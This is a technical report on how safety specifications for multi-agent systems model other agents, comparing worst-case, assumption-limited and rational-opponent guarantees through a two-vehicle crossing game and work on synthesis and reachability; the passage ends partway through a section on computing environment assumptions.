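# Worst-case and rational opponents in safety specifications for multi-agent systems

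## What a guarantee about interacting agents says

Many computer systems interact with agents their designers do not control, as a server does with clients, a vehicle with other traffic, and a robot with people. A designer cannot prove such a system safe by examining it alone, because what happens also depends on what the other agents do. A safety guarantee must therefore specify which behaviour of those agents it covers. It can cover everything they are able to do, only what would serve their own goals, or some range in between. Most of the tools come from formal verification, in which computer scientists prove that programs meet their specifications, and game theory, the study of agents whose results depend on one another's choices. In this report, a specification is a precise statement of which runs of the whole system are acceptable, and an opponent is any agent whose behaviour the designer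 does not control, whether or not it is hostile.

Verification has traditionally treated a system's environment as hostile. In *Rational Synthesis*, Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009) objected that the agents in that environment often have goals other than making the system fail, and asked whether a designer could make use of that. In *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2024) also consider agents' goals, because the overall goal of a human operator or a sophisticated robot may be fairly easy to state, while an exact model of either is often too complex to write down.

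### The crossing game

Two vehicles, A and B, arrive at a crossing that has room for one at a time. We control A. In each round, each vehicle chooses Go or Wait without seeing the other's choice for that round. If both go before either has crossed, they crash and the game ends. If only one goes, it crosses, and the other can cross safely in any later round. If both wait, they face the same choice in the next round.

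A's designer asks that A never crash and that it eventually cross. B has the same goal for itself. Crossing second is no worse for either vehicle than crossing first, and neither gains by harming the other.

A strategy is a deterministic rule that picks an agent's next action based on what has happened so far. One strategy for A and one for B therefore determine a single run, which is the whole sequence of states from the start onwards. The two strategies that matter most for A are go-first, where A goes in round 1, and yield, where A goes only after B has crossed. B has the same two strategies with the roles swapped, so pairing one of A's with one of B's gives four runs.

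| A plays | B plays | What happens | Goals met |
|---|---|---|---|
| go-first | yield | A crosses in round 1, B in round 2 | both |
| yield | go-first | B crosses in round 1, A in round 2 | both |
| go-first | go-first | Crash in round 1 | neither |
| yield | yield | Both wait forever | neither |

### Safety, liveness and a little temporal logic

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) precisely distinguish demands like "never crash" from demands like "eventually cross". They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states. If a run stops, they repeat its last state forever, so a run that crashes in round 1 stays crashed. A property is a set of such sequences.

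A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. A crash is an example, since nothing later undoes it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. For example, however long A has waited, it may still cross. The definition counts any sequence of states as a continuation, even one that the rules of a particular game exclude, so it does not matter that a crashed vehicle stays where it is. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A's full specification is such an intersection, and is itself neither a safety property nor a liveness property.

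An observer at the roadside can report a crash in the round it occurs, but can never report that A has failed to cross eventually. As Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) remark about liveness in general in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, we may not have waited long enough. With a deadline, the requirement becomes a safety property, such as "A is across after two rounds", which anyone can check at the end of round 2.

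Temporal logic is a notation for such properties, and three of its operators are enough here. *G p* means that p holds from now on, always. *F p* means that p holds now or at some time in the future, and *X p* that p holds in the next state; *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) gives the same readings. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if ... then", A's specification becomes

φ = G ¬crash ∧ F crossed(A).

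The first state comes before round 1, so the two-round deadline is written X X crossed(A). Operators can also be nested. G(request → X grant) holds when a grant comes one step after every request, and G F p holds when p is true infinitely often.

### Best responses and equilibria

Whether we can infer B's behaviour from B's goal depends on what B expects A to do. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible for an agent, given what the others play. If A plays go-first, B's best responses are the strategies that wait in round 1 and go at some later time, when A is out of the way. If A plays yield, B's best responses are the strategies that eventually go while A is waiting.

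Li, Lorini and Mittelmann (2025), in *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games*, use a nearly identical example in which each vehicle also prefers standing still to a collision. Adding this preference would not change B's best responses. If B knows A's strategy, it can always cross unharmed by going in round 1 if A waits then, and otherwise by waiting one round and following. B's best responses are therefore exactly the replies that get it across unharmed, regardless of how it ranks standing still and a collision.

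A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each agent, from which no single agent gains by deviating alone. Go-first against yield is an equilibrium, whichever vehicle plays which. Both going first and both yielding are not equilibria, since either vehicle would do better by switching to the other strategy. Every Nash equilibrium of this game brings both vehicles across without a crash, because in any other outcome some vehicle could have done better by deviating alone. If they crashed, either could have waited in that round and followed the other. If both waited forever, either could have gone in round 1. If only one crossed, the other could have gone after it.

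The goals of A and B are thus compatible. The vehicles can still fail to coordinate if they act on different equilibria, for instance if each goes because it expects the other to yield. The definition of an equilibrium does not rule this out, because it only considers one agent deviating while the others keep to their part.

### Enforcing a property whatever the others do

The strictest kind of guarantee does not depend on what B wants. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduces a logic for stating such guarantees about open systems, whose behaviour depends on their environment as well as on their own state. Older temporal logics let an engineer ask whether all runs have a property, or whether some run has it. The new logic also lets an engineer ask whether the system can make its own choices so that the property holds whatever choices the environment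 makes.

The logic has an operator for coalitions, which are sets of agents. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is true when the members of C have strategies, one each, such that every run compatible with those strategies satisfies ψ. The remaining agents may make any available move at any step. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) states the condition as "some strategies for C, for all strategies of the rest". This is equivalent because each compatible run results from some choice of strategies by the remaining agents. The condition does not depend on the other agents' goals, and their choices may be "strategic or not", in the words of *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* (2020).

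In the crossing game, ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩φ is true because the two vehicles can cooperate to let A cross safely. If A yields, nothing B does can cause a crash, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬crash is also true. But ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is false because no strategy of A guarantees that it crosses safely whatever B does, so φ is unrealizable in the worst case.

Alur and colleagues illustrate the gap between these formulas with a protocol for shared memory in a multiprocessor machine. Engineers had specified that a given processor must never permanently lose access to a memory cell. They wrote this as a requirement that the processors could always act together so that the given processor would eventually read and write the cell, which Alur and colleagues call collaborative possibility. The engineers needed adversarial possibility, under which the processor can obtain access no matter what the other processors do.

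The order of the quantifiers matters too. *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (2023) writes Bφ for a companion operator that holds when B cannot avoid φ, meaning that every strategy of B admits some run that satisfies φ. This is true in the crossing game, because a designer who knows B's strategy can always find a strategy that gets A across safely. But no single strategy for A succeeds against every strategy of B, and a designer normally has to commit to one before knowing which B will turn up.

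A could close that gap if it saw B's choice before making its own in each round. It would then go exactly when B waits, and so satisfy φ whatever B did. In an example from Alur and colleagues, a process sets one variable while its environment sets another. Letting the environment see the process's choice within the same step adds no new runs, but it gives the environment a strategy for keeping the two variables equal at all times, which it lacked before. The set of possible runs therefore does not determine what an agent can enforce.

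### The opponent set

All the guarantees discussed so far, and the weaker ones that assume something about B, have one form. Write σ for the system's strategy, τ for the opponent's, and E(σ) for the opponent set, the set of opponent strategies against which the guarantee must hold. Then

σ guarantees φ against E when, for every τ in E(σ), the run of σ against τ satisfies φ.

If there are several opponents, τ consists of one strategy for each. A specification is realizable against E if some σ guarantees it. A guarantee is worst-case when E(σ) contains every strategy available to the opponents in the model. In that case, "φ is realizable" means the same as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ.

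When the opponent set is the same for every σ, removing strategies from it preserves every existing guarantee, since there are fewer cases to check, and may make more specifications realizable. In the crossing game, against all of B's strategies, A can guarantee that it never crashes, but not that it also crosses. If the set is limited to strategies with which B eventually goes as long as A keeps waiting, yield guarantees all of φ, because B will clear the crossing at some point and A will follow. Neither yield nor any other crash-free strategy can guarantee that A is across after two rounds, however. A would have to go in round 1 or round 2 while B might still be waiting, and for each of those rounds, the set includes a strategy with which B goes in that round. If the set is limited further to strategies with which B goes in round 1, yield meets the deadline too.

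Each step narrows the guarantee, which no longer covers the strategies that the designer has removed. If the opponent uses one of those strategies, the damage can be severe. For example, a vehicle A that waits once and then goes in round 2 regardless will cross on time without crashing if B goes in round 1, but will crash if B hesitates for one round and then goes. The yield strategy would have waited in the second case, but a proof against the smallest set does not distinguish it from A's strategy.

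Fisman and colleagues describe the assumption of rationality as a restriction of this sort. Classical synthesis, the automatic construction of a system from its specification, requires the system to cope with all inputs. Assuming that the agents pursue their goals leaves fewer inputs to cope with. But what is rational for B depends on what A does, so the set of opponents changes with σ. If A plays yield, going in round 1 is a best response for B, while waiting for A to cross leaves both vehicles standing. If A plays go-first, waiting until A has crossed is a best response, and going in round 1 is a terrible one.

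If opponents are assumed to be rational, each revision of the system requires a new opponent set, because B's best response depends on A's policy. Suppose a designer collects the best responses to yield, then changes A to go-first and tests it against the same set. She will find a crash, although a B that knew of the change would have waited. If she instead changes A from go-first to yield and keeps the old set, she will find a deadlock that an informed B would have prevented by going.

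The same dependence gives the system some influence over its opponents. In an example from Fisman and colleagues, two agents share files. Each has the goal G F(I download ∧ the other uploads), and neither has any reason of its own to upload. No strategy secures this goal for the first agent against every partner, since a partner can refuse to upload. But the first agent can announce that it will upload in the first step and then copy whatever the other did in the previous step. A partner that stops uploading for good will soon have nothing to download, so it can reach its own goal only by also meeting the first agent's goal. The announcement therefore removes partners that refuse to upload from the set of rational opponents.

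In the definition used by Bruyère and colleagues, the system first announces σ and may not change it afterwards. The others then settle on strategies that form a Nash equilibrium among themselves with σ held fixed, which for a single opponent just means a best response. Bruyère and colleagues ask whether some σ keeps the system's cost below a given bound in all of these equilibria. This is the schema above with an E that depends on σ. It assumes that the opponents know σ or predict it correctly, and that they have the goals the designer ascribes to them. If σ leaves the opponents with no rational response, E(σ) is empty and the guarantee holds vacuously. Bruyère and colleagues restrict themselves to non-negative costs partly because this can happen in simple games with negative costs.

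A worst-case guarantee also holds for every other opponent set, whether or not the set depends on σ, because the worst case already includes every possible opponent. When such a guarantee is impossible or impractical, the designer has to choose a smaller E. Designers usually express limits on behaviour as a formula Ass → Gua, which, as Bloem and colleagues explain, requires the system to satisfy the guarantees Gua whenever the environment satisfies the assumptions Ass. Rational synthesis assumes equilibrium play and constructs a system that meets its specification when the other agents pursue stated goals. Undominated play requires less of the opponents, who need only avoid plainly inferior strategies.

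| Opponent set | Strategies in it | Changes with σ? | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | All that the model allows | No | The opponents' possible actions |
| Limited behaviour | Those that keep to a stated assumption, such as "B goes sooner or later if A keeps waiting" | No | That the assumption is true |
| Equilibrium play | Those that form a Nash equilibrium among the opponents, given σ | Yes | The opponents' goals, and that they anticipate σ |
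| Undominated play | Those that no other strategy matches against every opponent and beats against at least one | No | The opponents' goals |

Go-first is safe against only one of the four sets in the table, equilibrium play. The other three include a B that goes in round 1. Such a B belongs to "everything", satisfies the assumption in the table, and is undominated because it succeeds against some versions of A that would defeat a more patient B. Equilibrium play excludes it, but only when A goes first.

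## Guarantees against every possible opponent

Reactive synthesis constructs systems that keep interacting with their environment. It has considered every possible opponent since Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner gave the field its classical form in 1989. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) cites their work for the idea that designing a controller can mean solving a game between two players.

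### Synthesis as a zero-sum game

*Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (Randour, 2016) describes the game as a pebble moving over a graph. The nodes are the possible states of the system and its surroundings, and the edges are the available actions. Player 1 is the system, and player 2 is the environment, which stands for everything the designer does not control. A designer who faces several other agents therefore merges them into one player. The players' moves produce a run. Player 1 wins if the run satisfies the specification and player 2 wins otherwise, so the game is zero-sum.

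A winning strategy for player 1 gives a worst-case guarantee. It is also a complete design, since it specifies the system's action in every situation that can arise. The designer can merge the other agents into a single enemy without believing that such an enemy exists. Merging them does not change the guarantee, because the combinations of their strategies already include those in which they act together as a single enemy would.

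Randour uses the example of a robotic lawnmower to show how cautious a controller can be when it must guard against every possible opponent. The mower must keep cutting the grass forever, never run out of battery or fuel, and take at most ten time units per action on average. In sunshine it can mow slowly, which takes ten time units and no energy, or fast, which takes two time units and uses one unit each of fuel and battery. The noise of fast mowing may wake a cat that attacks the mower, and repairs then take 40 time units. Randour's controller mows slowly whenever the sun shines. When it is cloudy, it mows on battery if it can, on fuel if it cannot, and otherwise rests at its base. It never mows fast, because the adversary could send the cat every time. The game contains no probabilities, so it would be the same even if the cat attacked only once in ten years.

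### The case for assuming the worst

The argument for this method is that designers often do not know what the other agents want, but they do know which actions those agents can take. If a system meets its specification whichever of these actions the others choose, the designer needs no theory of their motives, beliefs or competence. In the crossing game, the guarantee covers a hostile B, a confused B and a B with a software fault, as long as B only goes or waits.

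The value of a guarantee against every opponent depends on the stakes. Randour compares two decisions a commuter might face. Someone choosing between a car and a yearly train pass should look at the average journey time. Before an important meeting, the same person may sensibly take the route that is certain to arrive on time, even if it is slower on average. A crash is like missing the meeting because good results on other days do not make up for it.

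Engineers can also combine worst-case guarantees without analysing the combined system. Suppose one component guarantees φ₁ in every environment and another guarantees φ₂ in every environment. When the two are connected, each becomes part of the other's environment. Both guarantees already cover every environment, so φ₁ and φ₂ still hold.

Bloem and colleagues give an example with two processes. The first must switch its output on infinitely often, but never in two consecutive steps. The second must switch its output on exactly one step after the first does. If the second process copies the first one's output a step later, it is correct whatever the first process does. An engineer could instead give the second process a fixed timetable to match a first process that switches on every third step. That pair works, but the second process fails if someone replaces the first with one that switches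 on every second step, even though the replacement also meets its own specification.

However, the combined system has only the properties that its parts guarantee. If both vehicles in the crossing game yield, they don't crash, but they wait forever.

### What the model leaves out

Assuming that designers know an opponent's available actions is harder to defend than assuming that they do not know its motives. In the crossing game, B cannot stall halfway across, reverse, or ram a waiting vehicle, but real vehicles can do all three. Yield is safe against every B in the model because the model's author decided that a waiting vehicle is out of danger.

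A designer who treats stopping as safe assumes that others will not run into the stopped robot. *TASC* (2026) tests a navigation system for service robots in simulated crowds and adds a rule that stops the robot's forward motion whenever the predicted time to a collision falls below a threshold. With a threshold of half a second, the rule removed only 6 to 15% of the collisions. With a threshold of two seconds and ten pedestrians, it raised the collision rate to 30.9%, because pedestrians walked into the stopped robot. That rate depends on how much the simulated pedestrians give way, so it does not predict how often real people would do this.

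A model can also omit a way for B to influence A. For example, A may learn by radio that B has crossed, while the model includes only truthful messages. A real B that sends the message too early can cause a yielding A to drive into its path. The proof that yield never crashes still holds for the vehicles in the model, but it does not cover this B.

Engineers who work with continuous motion face the same limits in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for calculating the states from which a controller can keep a vehicle safe. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) defines the set of states from which a vehicle can safely reach a target. In words,

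R is the set of states x for which there is a control u such that, for every disturbance d, the motion from x reaches the target and avoids the unsafe region until then.

The quantifiers are the same as in synthesis. *DualShield* (2026) applies the method to driving by letting the other driver choose the disturbance. It computes the states from which our vehicle cannot prevent a collision if the other driver makes the worst possible manoeuvres.

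These calculations also assume a lot about our own vehicle. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Controlled and Forced Transitions* (2023) reports accidental collisions in experiments with a method whose guarantee required perfect knowledge of the robot's state. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) simulates cars on race tracks with a controller that relies on an estimate of the road's grip. When the true grip coefficient was 0.72, the violation rate was 73% with an estimate of 0.92 and 17% with an estimate of 0.52. Overestimating grip was much more dangerous, but underestimating it did not restore the guarantee.

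The opponent's knowledge matters less as long as A's strategy is deterministic. In any run against A, an ignorant B could blindly play the same sequence of moves as a well-informed B, and the guarantee already covers the ignorant B. This no longer holds if A makes random choices.

### A specification that no strategy meets

If A's specification were only "never crash", a synthesis tool might well return a vehicle that never moves. The full specification φ also requires A to cross eventually, which makes φ unrealizable in the worst case.

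To see why, suppose A follows a deterministic strategy and B keeps waiting. If A never goes, B can wait forever, and A never crosses. Otherwise, A first goes in some round k, and B can wait until that round and go at the same time. A has seen only a waiting B up to that point, so it still goes, and they crash. For example, B defeats go-first by going in round 1 and yield by never going.

Such a reply is a counterstrategy, a strategy with which the opponent makes the system violate its specification. B needs different counterstrategies for different versions of A, so it has to know A's strategy or guess it correctly. In worst-case analysis, as de Alfaro and colleagues point out, it does not matter how unlikely the opponent is to choose the right reply, because a winning strategy has to defeat every possible reply.

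The counterstrategy also harms B. If A goes in round k, B crashes, and if A yields, B can defeat it only by never crossing either. Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard (2017), in *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games*, object to treating the environment as hostile, as Fisman and colleagues do. They give the example of a server whose purpose is to handle requests and clients whose only goal is to have their own requests granted.

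Bloem and colleagues explain that standard synthesis considers only the worst case, so if it finds no winning strategy, it returns "unrealizable" instead of a system. In the crossing game, the engineer gets no system, although yield would bring A across safely against every B that eventually goes.

The problem can also arise in a system that the tool did build, if events lead to a state from which the system can no longer guarantee its goal. Such a state counts as lost, so the tool may choose any behaviour there. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system that can guarantee timely service for up to about a hundred planes. It might handle many more if they do not all signal an emergency at once, but a tool that covers only the worst case need not design it to do so. Researchers have developed best-effort strategies for such situations.

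Counterstrategies can also help a system with a human operator, such as an autopilot or driving assistance, decide when to call that operator. In a method described by Bloem and colleagues, the controller checks whether its environment is behaving as a counterstrategy would, and calls the operator in good time if it is. In the crossing game, if B keeps waiting, its behavior fits a counterstrategy, and A should ask for help before crossing. If B goes while A is waiting, its behavior does not fit one, and A can follow it across.

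### The freezing robot problem

Robots in crowds face a similar difficulty, which *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, even though a usable path typically exists.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that even perfect predictions of where people will walk would not guarantee a robot a free path through a crowd. Many engineers have worked on better predictions because uncertainty seems the obvious cause of the problem. Trautman's planner chooses the path with the lowest expected cost, which combines the path's length with penalties for collisions. If the planner knows exactly where each of n pedestrians will be at every moment, a path's expected cost is its cost against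 those n trajectories. As n grows, the trajectories fill more of the fixed floor area, and the lowest achievable cost rises until no free path remains. Uncertainty makes the problem worse because it enlarges the area where someone might be.

The argument is informal and applies only when the crowd is dense enough or has an awkward shape. Even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder form such a shape, because a robot that expects them to stay in formation has to go all the way around.

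Trautman blames the assumption that people will walk the same way whatever the robot does. People in a crowd make room for one another, and they would do the same for the robot. He therefore treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts all the paths jointly, giving a low probability to any combination that brings two members close together. If someone doesn't make way, the robot's observations eventually outweigh its expectation that they will, and it goes around them. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that everyone will give way whatever the robot does, because it would make the robot aggressive and potentially dangerous.

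He tested these ideas in 488 runs through a university cafeteria at peak hours. The most developed joint planner did about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely, at densities approaching one person per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot that did not expect people to make room took a highly evasive path and hit a wall.

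The cafeteria results do not directly measure worst-case planning, because the planner that ignored cooperation relied on predictions of how people would move. But a worst-case planner would freeze at least as readily, since if no path is safe when people move as predicted, no path is safe however they move.

### The cost in driving and crowd navigation

How much a Hamilton-Jacobi controller loses through caution depends partly on when it takes over. The method assigns each state a value, the smallest safety margin the vehicle will have from there on if steered as well as possible. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that controllers derived directly from this calculation never let the value fall, which makes them overcautious. Engineers usually respond by turning the controller into a safety filter, which overrides an ordinary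 controller only near the boundary of the safe states.

With filters of this kind, the measured loss of performance can be small. In the race-track simulations of *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, a filter designed to be robust to uncertain grip averaged 12.66 metres per second, about 3% slower than the 13.07 averaged by one that adapted to the actual grip. Neither committed a violation on any of eleven unfamiliar tracks. However, the uncertainty in this experiment was about the road, which does not respond to the car as an opponent can.

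*ConDR* (2026) compares several neural networks that approximate worst-case Hamilton-Jacobi values, including new ones designed to err on the side of caution. In two of its simulated tasks, a pursuer steers straight at the vehicle or follows an approximation of the worst possible strategy. The cautious filters had fewer collisions, and in nearly every case they overrode the ordinary controller at most half a percentage point more often than the older filter did. The exception was a quadrotor with no pursuer, where they intervened in 1.4% of steps instead of 0.6%. Since the older filter also planned for the worst case, these figures measure the effect of a more careful approximation, not what the vehicle would have gained by assuming a milder opponent.

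Evidence of a large loss of performance is weaker. *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (Noronha and Oh, 2026; manuscript completed in 2020) states that a vehicle relying on reachability alone would tend to stay where it is near a cyclist. The paper does not measure this, as it compares human drivers with two systems that combine reachability with learning. Its remedy is to let the cyclist's assumed behaviour depend on the vehicle's actions, which usually leaves fewer movements to guard against.

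Engineers still measure freezing as a failure when robots move through crowds. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) records the fraction of time a robot spends below a low speed threshold. In *TASC*, a robot that stopped two seconds before a predicted collision ran out of time before reaching its goal in 14.0% of runs with ten pedestrians. Eight learned policies in the same study, trained without information about the time to a collision, ran out of time in fewer than 1.5% of runs. The gap shows that caution can keep a robot from reaching its goal in time, but a stopping rule is much cruder than a worst-case planner, so it doesn't show how often a good worst-case planner would fail this way.

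These studies therefore don't support a single figure. None of them compares two planners on the same road, one that assumes the worst of other drivers and one that assumes something milder. That comparison would settle the matter for driving.

### Choosing the round at random

So far A's strategy has been deterministic, and B's counterstrategy relied on this. Suppose A instead draws a number k uniformly from 1 to N before the game starts. It waits until round k and then goes. If B crosses earlier, A follows in the next round.

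If B cannot see the draw, it can cause a crash with probability at most 1/N. While A waits, B's strategy fixes the first round j in which B goes, if it ever does. If j is smaller than k, B crosses first and A follows. If j is larger than k, or B never goes, A crosses alone in round k. They crash only if j equals k, which has probability 1/N for any j up to N and zero for larger j. If B also chooses at random, the probability of a crash is an average of these values, so it is still at most 1/N. If they do not crash, A is across by the end of round N.

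Watching A wait does not help B. When round j begins, B can infer that k is at least j, so the chance that A goes in this round has risen to 1/(N − j + 1). But A waits that long only with probability (N − j + 1)/N, so the product of the two probabilities is 1/N for every j.

A cannot do better if it has to be across by round N. Suppose B picks a round uniformly from 1 to N. If A plans to go in a fixed round unless B has already gone, both go in that round with probability 1/N. If A always waits for B to go first, it misses the deadline when B picks round N, which also has probability 1/N. Mixing these plans cannot bring the risk below 1/N.

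With N = 100, the probability of a crash is at most 1%, and if B never goes, A waits until round 50.5 on average. Doubling N halves the bound on the risk but roughly doubles the wait. The bound applies to each crossing separately, so the risk accumulates over repeated crossings. With N = 1,000 and a thousand crossings, each against a B that picks some round up to 1,000, the probability of at least one crash is about 63%.

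De Alfaro and colleagues study a game with the same structure, which they call hide-or-run. One player hides behind a hill and wants to get home, and the other has a single snowball. The first player is hit if they run while the opponent throws, but gets home if they run while the opponent waits. If the opponent throws while the first player is hiding, the first player can then go home safely. Hiding corresponds to A's Wait, running to A's Go, and throwing to B's Go.

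If the hidden player runs with probability p in every round, it gets home with probability at least 1 − p. A could use the same rule at the crossing without having to remember a number. With p = 1/N, the bound on the risk is the same as for the draw. But against a B that never goes, A would take N rounds on average, about twice as long as with the draw, and there would be no upper limit on how long it might take.

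De Alfaro and colleagues distinguish three degrees of certainty with which a player can reach a goal whatever the opponent does. Their classification applies directly to the crossing game because a crash ends the game, so A satisfies its specification exactly when it reaches the far side.

| Degree | What the player can ensure | Example | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | It reaches the goal in every run | A crosses if it sees B's choice before making its own | Bounded |
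| Almost-sure | It reaches the goal with probability 1 | Hitting someone who guards one of two windows, by tossing a coin before each throw | Bounded on average |
| Limit-sure | For every ε > 0, some strategy reaches the goal with probability above 1 − ε | Hide-or-run, and the crossing game | Grows without limit as ε shrinks |

The crossing game is limit-sure but not almost-sure. If A has any chance of going while B has only waited, B can go in the first such round and may cause a crash. If A has no such chance, B can wait forever, so A never crosses. A can make the risk of failure as small as it likes, but not zero. For finite games, de Alfaro and colleagues give algorithms that find the states where each degree of certainty holds, in time at most quadratic in the size of the game.

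All of this depends on B not knowing the draw. If B can predict k, perhaps because it knows how A's random number generator works, it can go in round k and cause a crash every time. If a leak narrows k down to m equally likely rounds, B can cause a crash with probability 1/m. B can also cause a crash without predicting k if it can see A start to move and react within the same round. De Alfaro and colleagues likewise require both players to choose independently in each round, and note that randomizing gives no advantage in games where only one player chooses at a time.

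A designer who relies on the draw must therefore show that B cannot infer its outcome from anything B can observe, including the sound of A's engine. Yield's guarantee holds even if B knows A's entire program.

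## Assuming limits on what the others do

When no strategy works against every opponent, a designer can rule some opponents out by assuming limits on what they will do. The designer doesn't need a view about their motives to do this. A's designer may expect B to clear the crossing eventually simply because drivers usually do. The usual specification, Ass → Gua, then fails only in runs where the assumptions Ass hold and the guarantees Gua do not.

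If the assumptions turn out false, the system meets its specification no matter what else happens. That is reasonable when only the opponents can break the assumptions, but often the system can break them too. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises a win provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes of the match.

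### The loophole

In a formal example from Bloem and colleagues, a client makes requests and the system must grant each one in the next step. The designer assumes that the client makes infinitely many requests, but never repeats a request before receiving a grant. With r for a request and g for a grant, the specification is

(G F r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g).

Here ¬r W g means that r stays false until g becomes true, or forever if g never does. A system that never grants anything satisfies this formula. After its first request, the client must either ask again without a grant or stop asking for good, and either choice breaks an assumption. A client that never makes a request also breaks one.

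The same thing happens in the crossing game. Suppose A's designer writes the assumption "B eventually crosses" as F crossed(B), making the specification F crossed(B) → φ. If both vehicles go in round 1, they crash and B never crosses. The crash makes the assumption false and the implication true, so go-first meets its specification. If B waits in round 1, go-first brings A across safely. Go-first therefore satisfies the implication against every B. Yield does too, so a synthesis tool given only this formula could return either strategy.

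The designer wanted to exclude a B that never moves. But whether B crosses depends on A as well as B, so A can also satisfy the formula by stopping B from crossing.

### Four goals for a system with assumptions

Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a synthesized system. Plain implication achieves only the first.

| Goal | What the system should do | What plain implication permits in the crossing game |
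|---|---|---|
| Be correct | Meet the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold | No violation: A crosses safely whenever the assumption is true |
| Don't be lazy | Meet the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail | If A assumes that B goes in round 1 and B hesitates, A may drive into B in round 2 |
| Never give up | If it cannot enforce the guarantees, still meet them when the opponent's behaviour allows | Without an assumption, the tool returns "unrealizable", although yield succeeds against many versions of B |
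| Cooperate | Allow or help the opponents to satisfy the assumptions | A may crash into B and so prevent it from crossing |

A lazy system can keep failing long after a brief fault. In another of their examples, a system must answer requests from two clients immediately but can never serve both in the same step. The specification assumes that the clients never make requests at the same time. If they do so even once, the implication allows the system to ignore every request from then on. An engineer would want the system to serve one client, turn the other away, and then continue answering requests as before.

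One response is robust synthesis, which limits the ratio between how badly the system breaks its guarantees and how badly the opponents break the assumptions. Each can be measured, for instance, by counting the steps in which it happens. A short lapse by the clients can then cause only a short lapse in service. But Bloem and colleagues point out that existing methods optimize this ratio for the worst case, so the system may do less than it could when the opponents are more helpful. None of the methods they compared in 2014 achieved all four goals.

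### A stricter implication

Taking the order of events into account closes part of the loophole. Engineers often write specifications in GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1), a fragment of temporal logic, because tools can solve its synthesis problem efficiently. GR(1) synthesis uses a stricter form of the implication, in which the system must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, even if the environment will break some other assumption later.

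This rules out the system that never grants requests, because it breaks its guarantee one step after the first request, when the client has not yet done anything wrong. In the crossing game, the assumption F crossed(B) has no safety part for B to break, so A must never crash, which means that yield still qualifies but go-first no longer does.

The stricter reading does not protect liveness guarantees. Bloem and colleagues change the guarantee in their example from "grant in the next step" to "grant eventually", or G(r → F g). The system can then refuse all grants again, because it has not definitely broken the guarantee at any point before the client breaks an assumption. A's vehicle could do something similar if the model allowed it to block the crossing without touching B. There would be no crash, B would never cross, and A would not have to cross either.

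One remedy is to require that the system never prevent its environment from satisfying the assumptions. Bloem and colleagues report a sufficient condition from D'Ippolito and others, which is that the environment must be able to satisfy the assumptions whatever the system does. Bloem and colleagues call this condition rather strong.

### Assumptions that an opponent can enforce

*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) defines an environment assumption as a non-empty set of environment strategies. This opponent set does not depend on the system's strategy. A formula qualifies as an assumption only if some environment strategy makes it true against every system strategy, and the set then consists of all such environment strategies.

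"B eventually crosses" fails this test because B cannot guarantee its own crossing against every A, just as A cannot against every B. The corresponding opponent set is therefore empty, and any guarantee against it would be vacuous.

A's designer can repair the assumption by requiring only something B controls, namely that B goes at some point if A waits forever. B can enforce this by going in round 1. The strategies that enforce it are exactly the limited-behaviour set introduced earlier. Against that set, yield guarantees φ but go-first does not.

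The request-and-grant assumption also fails the test, because a client cannot keep making requests without repeating an ungranted one if the system never grants any. The designer can instead assume that the client makes infinitely many requests if each one is eventually granted. A client can enforce this, along with the ban on repeats, by waiting for each grant and then making another request. Under the revised assumption, a system that never grants a request violates its specification.

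Aminof and colleagues also show that once a formula has passed the test, every strategy that satisfies the plain implication guarantees the goal against the whole opponent set. The converse is false, because the implication also covers opponents that could not have enforced the assumption but happened to satisfy it in a particular run. Even so, a strategy of one kind exists exactly when a strategy of the other kind does, so engineers can check the assumption first and then use ordinary synthesis tools on the implication. In the worst case, the check takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula, as synthesis does.

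The proof of this result assumes that the players take turns and see each other's moves. It does not automatically apply to the crossing game, where both vehicles choose at once, although yield happens to meet both conditions there.

### Computing an assumption from the specification

Designers do not always know which assumption would make an unrealizable specification realizable. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute such an assumption from the specification alone and try to restrict the environment as little as possible.

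Their example comes from hardware design. A system must grant every request at some later step, but must not give a grant in the step after a cancel signal or another grant. If the environment sends cancel in every step, the system can't meet these requirements. Assuming that cancel never occurs would solve the problem, but a system built on that assumption would ignore the signal. A better assumption is that each request is followed by a later step without cancel. If the cancel-free step may also be the step of the request itself, the assumption is too weak, because the system may have just given a grant and be unable to give another in the next step. Infinitely many sufficient assumptions lie between these two.

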